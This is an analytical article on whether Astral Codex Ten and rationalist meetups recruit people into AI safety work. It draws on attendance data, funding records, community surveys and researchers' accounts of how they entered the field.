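# Astral Codex Ten and rationalist meetups as a route into AI safety work

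## What are ACX and rationalist meetups, and whom do they reach?

Astral Codex Ten (ACX) is a blog by Scott Alexander, the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes about medicine, science, politics and artificial intelligence. It succeeded his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex (SSC), in 2021. Many of its readers also read LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The rationalist community consists of people who read LessWrong, ACX and related writing and meet others who do. Its name refers to an interest in noticing and correcting errors in one's own thinking, and has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz.

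Effective altruism (EA) is a neighbouring movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. AI risk is one of their main causes. EA groups are based in cities or universities and meet to discuss these ideas and act on them. Effective altruists call work "longtermist" if it aims to improve the long-run future. This includes AI safety work, meaning paid or full-time research, policy or support work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

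Readers of ACX and LessWrong meet in person in well over a hundred cities, and some people say these meetups recruit newcomers into AI safety work. Testing that claim means estimating the meetups' counterfactual effect, which is the difference they made compared with what attendees would have done without them. A safety researcher who once went to a meetup might have taken the same job after only reading the blog at home. The effects of the blog and the meetups are hard to separate because Alexander works close to the field. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, he told readers he would help evaluate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a group with ties to the investor Jaan Tallinn that has concentrated on AI in recent rounds.

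Alexander has treated the meetups as a recruiting ground at least once. Several effective altruists joined his 2019 tour of American meetups, partly to steer attendees towards EA organisations. But in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, a call for organisers on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that a mainly social group suits his purpose, while a group that does rationality or altruism "activism" is "not really appropriate for what I'm trying to do here".

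### How a round of Meetups Everywhere works

Many cities have ACX groups that meet all year. Alexander noticed that plenty of readers were vaguely interested in these groups but never tried one until he promoted them on the blog. So twice a year he runs Meetups Everywhere, advertising meetups in many cities at once.

A round starts with a call for organisers. Volunteers fill in a form with a place, date, time and email address, and answer a few questions about how keen they are. Alexander advertises one meetup per city, so if two people volunteer in the same city, he or his coordinator picks one. An existing group can put forward one of its ordinary meetings. Alexander then posts the list on the blog. In spring 2026 the form closed on 26 March, the list was due a day or so later, and hosts could choose any date in April or May. The autumn round works the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Fall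 Meetups Everywhere* set a deadline of 23 August for meetups in September and October.

The coordinator, whose title is Meetups Czar, does most of the administration. Mingyuan was the first. Skyler Crossman, an organiser from the Boston group who posts on LessWrong as Screwtape, took over around the start of 2023. Scene Wiki's *Skyler*, an index of ACX posts, dates the first mention of the new czar to 30 January that year. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, the czar described the job as keeping the spreadsheets, paying reimbursements, advising new hosts and handling complaints too serious for a local organiser. The LessWrong team creates an event page for any meetup whose host has not made one.

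Alexander asks little of hosts beyond turning up with a sign. He suggests that they collect email addresses and set the date of the next meeting before people leave, but he advises against planned workshops or presentations, since people at a first meetup mostly want to talk. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) welcomes readers who are new, who differ from the typical reader, or who "hate ACX and everything it stands for". Alexander includes this invitation because, during the 2019 tour, many people told him they would not have come without a similar sentence assuring them that they would be welcome.

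There is no clear line between ACX and rationalist meetups. In the spring 2026 list, the Sydney host linked to a group called Rationalists of Sydney, and the Zagreb host promised a sign reading "ACX / LW / Rationality meetup, or some variation thereof". A few entries directly mention EA or AI. Copenhagen's meetup was themed around AI risk, though other topics were welcome. The Hobart host planned to combine the event with the local EA group, which had grown out of an earlier ACX meetup. Hobart is a clear example of a meetup leading to something more organised, although the result was another discussion group, and the listing doesn't mention any careers that came from it.

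Rationalists also gather outside these rounds. Crossman runs an annual "megameetup" on the American east coast. Many communities also hold a Secular Solstice, an evening of songs and readings, around the longest night of the year. *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026* (Screwtape, 2026) describes it as partly a celebration of human progress and partly a sombre reflection on the dangers facing civilisation.

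### Who pays

The meetups are cheap because volunteers host them, usually in a park, a café or somebody's flat. Crossman can reimburse hosts for nametags, food and drinks, though Alexander warned on Astral Codex Ten that reimbursement would probably be slower in 2026 than in 2025.

Some of the money appears to come from effective altruists. The grant-maker EA Funds runs several funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for a good deal of AI safety work. An aggregator of EA grants, citing EA Funds' *Grants Database*, lists about $22,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for ACX meetups and an $86,000 grant of April 2025 for coordinating rationality meetups. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. If they are right, the meetups are a very small item. Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues reported in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023) that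 the fund spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, so $22,000 is less than a day's spending at that rate.

The fund had supported rationalist gatherings before. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists grants of $50,000 to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for an offline hub for rationalists and effective altruists, and $30,000 to Eli Tyre for rationality and community-building projects. The same list, which totals $875,150, includes grants for AI alignment research. In EA Funds' *May-August 2021* (2021), the managers of a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, said they planned to evaluate applications from all kinds of local groups, including rationality groups. Funders who pay for both presumably expect the gatherings to help the research, which is weak evidence that they do.

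### How many people come

The first round ran from 4 April to 20 May 2017 in 65 cities and 16 countries, according to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, an analysis of organisers' reports. Hosts in 43 cities sent in data on their meetups, which drew between 3 and about 50 people. The mean was 16.7, roughly half the number who had said they were interested. The analyst suspected that the third of cities that sent no data had done worse.

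Better figures exist for 2019, because Mingyuan surveyed the organisers afterwards and Alexander wrote up the answers in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective*. Volunteers had planned 111 meetups, and organisers reported that 81 took place. The outcome of the other 30 is unknown. Total attendance was 1,476, with about a quarter in three cities: Boston (140), New York (120) and Berkeley (105). The typical meetup was much smaller. About twenty had five people or fewer, thirty had between five and ten, and thirty had more than ten. Seoul had four people, and Medellín had only the host, who said in the comments that another reader had got in touch a couple of weeks later.

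Alexander estimated that attendance at the publicised meetups was about 2.3 times a group's usual figure, but cautioned that many organisers had only a vague idea of what was usual. Meetups he visited on his tour drew 6.1 times their normal crowd, compared with 1.6 times for those he did not visit. The lower figure is the better guide to an ordinary round of meetups, since he never visits most cities.

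The lists have grown since then, though they peaked some years ago. For the autumn round, Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* listed 205 cities, *Meetups Everywhere 2023* listed 183 and *Meetups Everywhere 2024* listed 171. Alexander counted "over a hundred and eighty" in *Meetups Everywhere 2025*. Late entries raised that number, and Crossman put it at 195 in the comments on Raemon's *Meetup Month*. The spring 2026 list again had more than 180.

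These counts are of planned meetups, and some draw nobody. The Baghdad host for spring 2026 asked people to get in touch first because nobody had come to several earlier attempts. Alexander told that year's hosts to expect anywhere from zero to over a hundred people, with the largest crowds in big American cities and the smallest in countries where English is not the main language. At the 2019 average of 18 people, 180 meetups would draw roughly 3,300. The true figure is probably lower, since Alexander's tour inflated the 2019 average and some listed meetups fail. Still, a few thousand people per round is large compared with the number of jobs in AI safety, so only a small fraction would have to change careers for the meetups to matter.

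### Who comes, and who comes back

Most attendees are young men. Only five of the 2017 meetups reported attendees' sex, and these were 78 to 100% male, which the analyst thought roughly representative of the blog's readership. Most attendees were between about 20 and 35. About 30% of readers were programmers, according to the blog's own survey. In 2019 the ratio of women to men among organisers was almost twice that among SSC readers, which still implies a large majority of men. But Alexander also noticed that when a city had no group and he asked for someone to start one, a woman usually volunteered.

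In the blog's 2017 reader survey, 50% explicitly did not identify with LessWrong and 54% explicitly did not identify with EA. The survey covered readers in general, and people who attend meetups may well be closer to the community than the average reader. Still, the figures give some support to the recruiting claim. A meetup full of committed effective altruists would have few people left to recruit, but an ACX meetup probably includes a fair number of people who know about AI risk from the blog and have never thought of working on it.

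Attendees are likely to hear about AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), which were among the common topics at meetups in 2017, along with politics, book recommendations, rationalist fiction and programming. But Alexander found many of the 2019 meetups "kind of superficial", with people discussing a favourite post or their job and then going home. He saw much stronger communities in the Bay Area and Seattle, and attributed a good part of the difference to group houses, where several rationalists live together.

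A single evening of small talk seems unlikely to change a career, so it matters a lot whether newcomers return, but the data on this are very thin. Existing rationality or LessWrong groups ran about a fifth of the 2017 meetups. Some of these groups gained up to 20 newcomers from the announcement, while others gained none. Only two reported how many newcomers returned, and at best 17% came to the following meeting.

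The 2019 figures look far more encouraging but are probably less reliable. Across the 40 meetups with usable data, the number of new people who signed up for a mailing list equalled 77% of the group's previous regular attendance, which Alexander thought "implausibly large". Organisers reported 339 sign-ups in total, but most had no list or did not say how many had joined it. Giving an email address also takes little effort, and Alexander hoped to ask organisers a year later how many of these people had stayed.

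Some groups don't last. Of the 43 meetups with data in 2017, 25 had at least tentative plans to meet again. One organiser wrote in *Feedback and. . . oops, it's time to overthrow the organizers*, a message to the Boston mailing list, that groups most often end when the person running them gets busy and nobody else knows how to take over. One of the 2017 hosts worried that frequent meetings would attract mainly "hardcore fans", who would then form a circle less welcoming to everybody else. If so, the people who stay long enough for a meetup to influence them are also the most likely to have joined the community without it.

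Newer data may exist, since Crossman told the Boston group in April 2024, in *Post-ACX Everywhere Welcome!*, that the same feedback survey goes to ACX meetups worldwide. The answers do not seem to be public, so the main evidence on how many newcomers return still comes from two groups in 2017.

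## What do surveys show about how people enter the field?

In most of the relevant surveys, researchers ask people who already belong to EA or do longtermist work what brought them there. The results are informative about blogs, organisations and university groups, but much less so about ACX and rationalist meetups, which tend to be grouped into a broader category.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

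The most detailed of these surveys ran between September and November 2020. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, questioned 217 people, most of them doing longtermist work or interested in it. Participation was by invitation, and advisers suggested people who had come to their attention since 2017 and seemed likely to have unusually valuable careers.

Respondents first named the four things, such as a book or a parent, that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 influences that Open Philanthropy had listed in advance. One of the 34 covered rationality, LessWrong and SSC meetup groups together. "Slightly helped" counted as 1 point, "helped" as 3 and "helped me a lot" as 10, with matching negative scores for influences that had hindered the respondent.

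Rose, who carried out the survey for Open Philanthropy, reported that organisations got 60 to 70% of the credit, written content 20 to 30%, and groups and discussion platforms together 10 to 20%. The last category includes the meetups, but also EA groups and the LessWrong forum, which both did well, so the meetups' own share must be a good deal smaller.

It is unclear how much smaller. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, partly because it worried that readers would judge the low scorers too harshly, and its write-up doesn't discuss a separate score for the meetups. Open Philanthropy also identified two tiers of strong performers. The upper tier includes EA groups, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. The lower tier includes LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which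 runs workshops on reasoning. The meetups are in neither tier, so they were probably not among the strongest influences. All 34 influences, including the meetups, earned some points, but the best performers earned about 40 times as many as the worst.

This way of dividing the credit could understate the influence of meetups. Someone who changes career on the advice of a friend they met at a meetup may credit the friend instead. Rose counted interactions with specific people as a separate category, which received about 30% of the credit, compared with about 10% for groups and platforms. Open Philanthropy found that a personal contact played some part in how 79 of the 217 respondents (36%) first encountered EA or related ideas. Some of those contacts may have begun at a meetup, but the published figures don't separate them out.

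Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex introduced fewer respondents to the ideas than classes at school or university, where roughly 4% first came across them. The median respondent was 20 at the time of this first encounter, and the median year was 2015.

Ten of the 34 influences had some link to rationalist ideas. Respondents tended to dislike these more often than the others, and to say more often that they had been a hindrance, though some of the ten still had a high net score. Hindrance was also rare in general, making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences. However, as Rose pointed out, the survey mainly recorded success stories. Anyone whom the rationalists had put off completely would not have been invited, so the survey could not have picked up people who left AI safety for good because of a bad meetup.

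Most of the effects Open Philanthropy's survey picked up probably date from 2015 to 2018, before ACX and many of today's routes into AI safety existed. The answers depended on how the questions were asked. EA groups came first, or tied for first, when respondents answered freely, but fourth or seventh when they chose from a list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves, choosing one top influence from the list after favouring a different one in their free answers. Open Philanthropy suspected that some people who were asked whether an organisation had helped them answered whether they liked it instead.

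EA groups are the closest equivalent to meetups with detailed survey results. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, broke down the credit that respondents gave to 66 groups, excluding rationality meetups. University groups received 64% of the credit, or 76% when respondents with more promising careers were given more weight. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44%, or 53% when weighted. Most of the remaining groups were based in cities, as ACX meetups are.

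I expect the university groups' advantage to carry over, since a student who hasn't chosen a career is easier to redirect than a 32-year-old programmer with a mortgage.

A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said this was part of how it had influenced them. Among ACX readers, only the few hundred who host a meetup can have that experience.

### The funder's second survey

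Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people, including staff at AI labs and at technical and policy organisations. A member of its capacity-building team published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Respondents again named, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers.

Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), the EA Global conferences (12%) and Yudkowsky's writing (11%). LessWrong was named by 4% and Scott Alexander's writing by 3%, or nine people. The published table has no row for rationalist meetups, although it lists influences that only five people named. Its "Broad group" row, with 7%, is not defined and might include some meetups. Even if that row consisted entirely of meetups, they would be well behind university groups.

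The results may be biased, because some respondents were recruited through organisations that try to bring people into the field, and all of them knew that a funder of such organisations was asking. They may also be out of date, since the answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. Before 2023 many people reached AI safety through EA, but newcomers now more often encounter it directly. That change could help ACX meetups, where AI is a common topic, or make them less necessary.

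Training programmes are now an important step into the field. In the 2023 survey, six people named SERI MATS, an early version of the research training programme MATS, as one of their four main influences. This suggests the programme matters, but the survey doesn't show how those six found it. They could have heard of it from a blog, a university group or someone at a meetup.

### ACX in the 2024 EA Survey

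The think tank Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which is open to anyone involved in effective altruism and so reaches many people who do no AI safety work. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents said they had first heard of EA through ACX, up from 4.4% in 2022. When asked what was important to their getting involved, 25.4% chose ACX, compared with 59.2% for 80,000 Hours and 45% for personal contact with effective altruists. Respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, and on average they chose almost four.

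All the ACX figures are for the blog. Someone who learned about EA at an ACX meetup might have ticked ACX, personal contact or "other".

These figures are probably also too high, because 14.6% of respondents had reached the survey through ACX itself. Without those people, the share who first heard of EA through the blog falls from 8.4% to 4.6%, and the share who called the blog important falls from 25.4% to 16.8%. These drops imply that roughly 31% of the people ACX sent to the survey had first heard of EA through the blog, and that about 76% called it important. Both estimates are approximate because not everyone answered every question.

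The true shares probably lie somewhere between the two sets of figures. Advertising the survey on ACX brings in too many of the blog's readers, but removing everyone who came from the blog removes too many, because a perfectly representative survey would include some effective altruists who read ACX. 80,000 Hours has a similar problem, and its share of first encounters drops from 15.8% to 11.5% without the people it referred.

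Other surveys in this area may be even more skewed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser of a survey by the charity AI Safety Support estimated from the timing of the responses that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk. A reader who took that survey at face value could conclude that videos were the main route into AI safety.

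The 2024 EA Survey also shows who comes through the blog, and here ACX and EA groups look like near opposites:

| Respondents | First heard of EA through ACX | First heard of EA through an EA group |
|---|---|---|
| Less engaged in EA | 11.9% | 6.4% |
| Highly engaged in EA | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Men | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Women | 3.4% | 11.4% |

Less engaged respondents were also more likely than highly engaged ones to say ACX was important for getting involved in EA (31% against 20.6%), and less likely to say the same of EA groups (19% against 40.5%). Overall, about 8% of respondents had first heard of EA through a group, and 30.6% called one important for getting involved. White respondents were more likely than others to call ACX important (26.4% against 17.2%) and less likely to have first heard of EA through a group (7.5% against 11.6%). Men were more than twice as likely as women to call ACX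 important (28.8% against 13.1%).

The engagement figures matter most for the recruiting claim. Many people seem to read ACX, absorb some EA ideas and go no further. This may mean that the blog is not very effective at recruiting, but meetups could help by introducing solitary readers to people in the field. EA groups seem to do something similar, although people who join them were probably keener from the start, and the survey counts attending events as a sign of engagement. The survey cannot show whether ACX meetups have the same effect.

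LessWrong was the largest single source of new effective altruists in 2014, when 39.1% of respondents had first heard of EA there, but its share has since fallen to single digits. The proportion who called it important to getting involved fell from 44.1% to around 20% by 2017 and has stayed near that level. Much of the decline came from EA gaining other ways to reach people, above all 80,000 Hours, so LessWrong could have brought in as many people as before and still lost share.

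### What LessWrong and ACX readers report

Reader surveys instead start with the community and record what its members do. Crossman, the Meetups Czar, also runs the LessWrong census, which does include questions about meetups. In the 2024 census, 18.6% of respondents had attended a LessWrong meetup once or a few times and 16.4% attended regularly, compared with 25.8% and 14.1% the previous year. In 2024, 26% considered themselves effective altruists and another 31% said "sorta". The corresponding figures for identifying with the AI alignment community were 24% and 29%.

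One question is related to careers. When asked whether they had ever got a job or found an employee through the LessWrong community, 12.7% of respondents said yes and 6.3% said maybe. These figures are higher than I would have guessed, but they cover jobs of every kind, employers as well as employees, and the whole community, including the forum.

The sample is also small and unusually committed. Only 279 people answered in 2024, and about one in eight had organised a LessWrong meetup, which can't be true of the forum's readers in general. The person who looks after meetups runs the census, so it may well attract people who go to them. The figures describe the community's core better than its wider readership.

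About 17% of census respondents had found LessWrong through SSC or ACX. Of the 42 who had been in the community for a year or less, nine had come that way, slightly more than had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

ACX runs its own, far larger survey, which had 5,975 respondents in 2025. The highlights in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) cover subjects such as Long COVID, architecture and the punishment of shoplifters, but not meetups, EA or AI careers. Alexander also released the answers of about 5,500 people who agreed to share them, so other researchers can look for patterns he did not write up.

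### Why a correlation would not settle it

Even if meetup attendees were much more likely than other readers to work in AI safety, that would not show that the meetups were responsible, because readers who already care about AI risk have more reason to attend.

Comparing meetup attendees with other readers could be very misleading, as a made-up example shows. A blog has 1,000 keen readers, 5% of whom will go into AI safety whatever happens, and 9,000 casual readers, of whom 0.1% will. Half of the keen readers and 5% of the casual ones go to a meetup. About 25 of the 950 attendees (2.7%) end up in AI safety, compared with about 34 of the 9,050 other readers (0.4%). Attendees are about seven times as likely to enter the field, even though the meetups had no effect on who did.

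People may also start going to meetups after they begin working in AI safety, because their colleagues go or because they have moved to Berkeley, which has many AI safety jobs and many rationalists. A survey that covers only current jobs and past attendance would count them as people whom meetups led into the field.

Crossman ran into the same difficulty in the 2024 census. Of the 19 respondents who had attended CFAR classes or workshops, 37% felt very comfortable with goal-factoring, a technique CFAR teaches for working out what an activity is meant to achieve, compared with 11% of everyone else. After a commenter asked whether CFAR had made people more comfortable or had attracted those who already were, Crossman added a warning to the results that members of a push-up club can probably do more push-ups than the average person, but some of them joined because they liked push-ups.

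Asking people directly what influenced them, as Open Philanthropy did, avoids some of this trouble, but respondents then have to guess how their lives would have gone without those influences.

### What different conversion rates would mean

None of these surveys gives a conversion rate, the share of meetup attendees who go on to do AI safety work. The hypothetical figures below show what various rates would imply. They assume 1,500 attendees, close to the reported total for the 2019 round. The last column also assumes that four in five of those who entered the field would have done so without the meetup.

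| Hypothetical conversion rate | Attendees who enter AI safety | Those who would not have entered otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 15 | 3 |
| 5% | 75 | 15 |

The results range from almost no one to about as many people as a respectable training programme produces. The last column depends as much on the assumed share of people who would have entered the field anyway as on the conversion rate. If that share were only two in five, every number in the column would triple. Multiplying the table by the number of rounds held since 2019 would overcount, because many of the same people come each time.

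Small rates like these are also hard to measure. If 1% of attendees entered the field, compared with 0.5% of otherwise similar readers who didn't attend, a researcher would have to follow about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is probably more people than attend an entire round of Meetups Everywhere.

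## How can a meetup lead to a job in AI safety?

In the proposed path, a reader goes to more than one ACX meetup and gets to know someone who already works in EA or AI safety. After some long conversations, the reader joins an EA group, a course or a fellowship, and then applies for a job or moves to a hub such as Berkeley. The evidence for the later steps is much better than for the early ones. Many researchers have described how a fellowship or a personal contact brought them into the field, but very few seem to have said that they met the contact at a meetup.

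### Meeting the right person

Little is known about how many newcomers return, but many cities hold regular meetups. In Astral Codex Ten's spring 2026 list, the Ottawa and Baltimore hosts mentioned weekly meetups and the Ann Arbor host mentioned a monthly one. How often a group meets may matter a good deal. A commenter on Slate Star Codex reported that a local group quickly grew, and felt more like a community, after it went from one meetup a week to two, and said half a dozen other people had told them the same thing.

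Returning to a meetup won't help a would-be safety researcher much if nobody else there knows the field, and whether anyone does depends heavily on the city. The Berkeley hosts scheduled their spring 2026 meetup for shortly after LessOnline, a rationalist conference, and expected many visitors from out of town. A newcomer could easily end up talking to somebody who works on AI safety there, but probably not in Fargo or Bozeman. So readers are least likely to find a contact at a meetup in the places where they have no other way to find one.

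Large meetups are also a poor setting for a long conversation. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he met a lot of people on his 2019 tour "for about three minutes each". He was the guest of honour, so other attendees presumably had more time. But he noticed that people who sat at tables talked only to the three or four nearest them, and he began making everyone get up and mingle. Mingling improves a reader's chances of meeting a safety researcher, but a two-hour talk about whether to leave a software job would probably have to happen another day.

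### The 2019 recruiting trip

The clearest deliberate attempt to recruit at meetups came during that tour, when Buck Shlegeris led a few other Bay Area effective altruists along the East Coast for five days, going to SSC meetups and visiting EA groups. Shlegeris was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk.

Shlegeris spent about half his working time on recruitment and outreach, which made him unusually well placed to recruit people. He taught at a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists and handled admissions. He did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs. He also managed a grant programme that let people study machine learning for three months before trying to move into AI safety. Somebody he met at a meetup could have attended a workshop, won a grant and interviewed for a job, all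 through him, but it is unknown whether anybody did.

The group's first goal was to meet promising people at the meetups and move them into EA's recruiting pipeline. The other goals concerned people who were already effective altruists. Shlegeris wanted to spend a few hours one-to-one with newcomers, such as members of student groups, because he thought 80,000 Hours was finding people who were excited about AI safety but didn't yet know much about it. He also hoped to motivate effective altruists who were doing PhDs, or working in tech in order to donate their pay, to move to more useful work within about a year. A less important goal was to swap arguments with committed effective altruists. If the trip produced recruits, some may therefore have come from the EA groups rather than the meetups.

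Shlegeris wanted to talk to SSC readers in person because someone who knows the subject can use a conversation to find and address the objection that matters to each person. When smart people doubted that AI posed an existential risk, or that they should consider EA work, he found that their doubts often came from something true that the arguments they had seen did not address. An article that tried to answer every possible objection would be incredibly long. He therefore thought it especially valuable for experts to talk to people who had heard the arguments and felt very unpersuaded.

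He gave related reasons for talking to newer effective altruists. Many arguments had never been written up clearly, or were hard to find without the right background. Effective altruists, himself included, also sometimes expected a rough sketch of an argument to convince people, when it only showed that the question deserved serious thought.

This is a reasonable case for conversation over essays, and SSC meetups were a sensible place to try it, since many readers had already come across the arguments. But it only explains how people might change their minds. A programmer who is persuaded still needs the right skills and an employer, and probably has to be willing to take a pay cut.

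Shlegeris wrote afterwards that his predictions had mostly matched his impressions of the trip, and elsewhere he called it good. His write-up does not include how many people entered the pipeline or took jobs, so it cannot show whether the meetups were worth the effort. His impressions are also weak evidence because he organised the trip and believed in it beforehand.

Shlegeris concluded that longer stays would probably work better. His group spent less than 24 hours in each city and missed good opportunities because people were busy that day. Someone who wants 20 hours of conversation can choose the best 20 hours over ten days, spread the cost of travel over more meetings, and still do a normal job in between. He imagined an effective altruist working remotely from the East Coast for a month, mostly in Boston, with a weekend in New York and a few days somewhere like Yale. She would go to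 meetups and parties in the evenings. By visiting some places twice, she could see people again and meet others her first contacts had recommended.

Neel Nanda, then a student at Cambridge, worried that a visitor from a bigger community might seem patronising or weird. He thought a Bay Area effective altruist could put people in Britain off by seeming too confident, for example by asking strangers for one-to-one meetings. Shlegeris considered this crucial. He suggested that visitors make clear they speak only for themselves, not for all of effective altruism, and perhaps bring someone with different social skills.

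The coordinator of Berlin's EA group liked the idea of visits, and the reply shows why a city might need them. The group had about 30 regulars, and about 10 people interested in AI safety who were studying or working on AI-related subjects. Berlin also had an active rationality community. But it didn't have enough personal contact with EA organisations, because most of its keenest members had moved to Britain or the US to work for one. Successful recruiting can therefore make later recruiting harder, because the people who could have introduced newcomers to the field have left.

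### First-hand accounts

Few AI safety researchers appear to have publicly credited a meetup, and there is no clear case of a named researcher who discovered the field at an ACX, SSC or LessWrong meetup. The closest match is a researcher who already knew about the field and made a contact at a larger rationalist event.

This researcher had read about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for almost a decade. They thought it was the most important thing in the world but had never seriously considered working on it, because MIRI had given them the impression that the field needed only exceptional theorists. At the online LessWrong Community Weekend in 2020, they happened to chat with Linda Linsefors, the first person working in AI safety they had ever talked to. Linsefors made the field sound so inadequate that normal theoretical physicists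 might help. The researcher didn't quite believe this, but the conversation was part of why they tried AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the research, a bit over a year later.

More chance meetings followed. At an EA Global conference, the researcher started talking to Vivek Hebbar, whom they had never heard of, while both waited for the event to begin. They kept discussing neural networks for several weeks, and one of the ideas that came up eventually led to new research. Later, in the kitchen at MATS in Berkeley, someone introduced the researcher to singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how models learn, which turned out to be relevant to their work.

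This account includes nearly every step of the proposed path, from the first conversation to a training programme in Berkeley. But the event was a weekend gathering, not a local meetup, and the conversation was only one factor in the researcher's decision. Years of reading had already persuaded the researcher that the problem mattered. Linsefors changed their view of whether an ordinary scientist could be useful. A meetup could plausibly do the same for a long-time ACX reader who knows the arguments but has never met anyone in the field.

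Other researchers mostly credit things they read or people they met at university. An interviewer who spoke to eleven AI safety researchers found that all of them were at least familiar with EA or rationalist ideas, and that most were actively involved in one of the two communities. Eight of their careers began as follows:

| Researcher | What drew them in | An early step |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | Internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley |
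| William Saunders | Early rationalist and EA writing | MIRI's summer fellowship |
| Justin Shovelain | Writing by Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list, around 2003 | Fellowship at the organisation that became MIRI |
| Ondrej Bajgar | An article on the blog *Wait But Why* | Research scholars programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Scott Emmons | An ethics course, Peter Singer, *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours | PhD at Berkeley |
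| Stephen Casper | A university EA club and *Superintelligence* | Internship at CHAI |
| Vael Gates | Contact with CHAI during a PhD at Berkeley | A technical AI safety project |
| Dan Hendrycks | A suggestion from Bastian Stern in his first year at university | PhD at Berkeley |

None of these eight accounts mentions a meetup. They are short summaries, so an interviewer could easily have left one out, and the eleven researchers were not a random sample. Still, if meetups were a common way into technical research, at least a few would probably appear. Rationalist writing helped Saunders and Turner, apparently without a meetup. Casper, Gates and Hendrycks benefited from people they met in person, but all three met them at university.

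The same is true of Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on an interim basis. She came across EA while studying in Melbourne, then worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell and for Open Philanthropy, where she recommended grants on AI policy. Without evidence that a local rationalist meetup played a part, she is better counted among the people who came in through EA as students.

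The last step, from a contact to a job, is easier to document. *how i switched careers from software engineer to ai policy* describes an engineer who at first ignored the advertisement for the job because it was for an internship, they were not a student, and it required experience of planning events. Then somebody who knew them from volunteering at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, and knew they were looking for AI safety work, wrote to ask whether they would be interested. The engineer had to list relevant experience and rate their own skills, asked friends for an outside view of both the skills and the job, and was hired.

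A friend from a meetup could give the same kind of nudge. But a recommendation from a fellow volunteer is probably worth more to an employer, because the volunteer has seen the person work, not just talked with them in a park for an afternoon.

### Overlap with EA groups

There is better evidence that meetups lead people to EA groups. One person who had interviewed organisers of many EA, rationality and ACX groups found that the groups often first attracted enough people to get started during one of Alexander's publicity rounds. An organiser in Houston used ACX meetups to find people interested in EA and put them in touch with a local EA organiser, and in September 2022 hoped to do the same in Norfolk, Virginia.

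The Houston case is the clearest example of an ordinary meetup deliberately sending people to an EA group. But the evidence is one organiser's recollection, with no figure for how many people moved. It doesn't show that any of them chose to work on AI, since EA groups also attract people who care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare.

Most meetups don't advertise a link of this kind. Of about 194 listings in Astral Codex Ten's spring 2026 round, only six (3%) pointed to an EA group:

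- The Hobart host planned a joint event with the local EA group.
- The Madrid and Riga hosts linked to EA groups' pages.
- Portland's link led to a combined group for EA and rationality.
- In Timișoara, the sign on the table was to read "ACX-EA".
- The Belgrade host used an email address from a Serbian EA organisation, which is the weakest link of the six.

None of the listings pointed to an AI safety group. The closest was Copenhagen's meetup on AI risk. Edinburgh's group planned to discuss three articles about the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, but AI was only that month's subject. The group meets about once a month to discuss readings related to ACX.

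The true overlap must be larger than 3%. An organiser who expected 25 to 50 people at the Berlin meetup also advertised it on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, but Berlin's entry in the ACX list doesn't mention EA. Many other hosts gave only an email address or a link to a group chat, so an attendee might not learn that the host also runs an EA group until they talked.

People who want to recruit for AI safety can also hold their own meetups. AI Safety Australia and New Zealand ran monthly ones in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Wellington and Canberra for eight months, finding attendees mainly through LinkedIn and email. About ten people came to each, and about half were new. The organiser estimated that each new AI safety connection cost only about $6, though a connection is still far from a career change.

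These events make the early steps much shorter, because everyone who comes has some interest in AI safety and is likely to meet others who share it. They may also reach cities that ACX misses, such as Melbourne and Brisbane, which were not on the spring 2026 list. An ACX meetup, however, can give recruiters access to people who would never sign up for an AI safety event. This helps only if someone at the meetup can tell those people about the field.

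### What organisers want

Many organisers don't want to recruit anyone. Alexander prefers social groups to activist ones, and the hosts who commented on his 2019 retrospective at Slate Star Codex were mainly interested in good conversation. The Stockholm group started each meetup with a well-known rationalist article, but the conversation usually moved to other subjects after a few minutes. The host of a southern Bay Area meetup never planned content and said that a set topic or reading would make them less keen to attend a meetup. The spin-offs from Washington's meetup were games, museum visits and short hikes.

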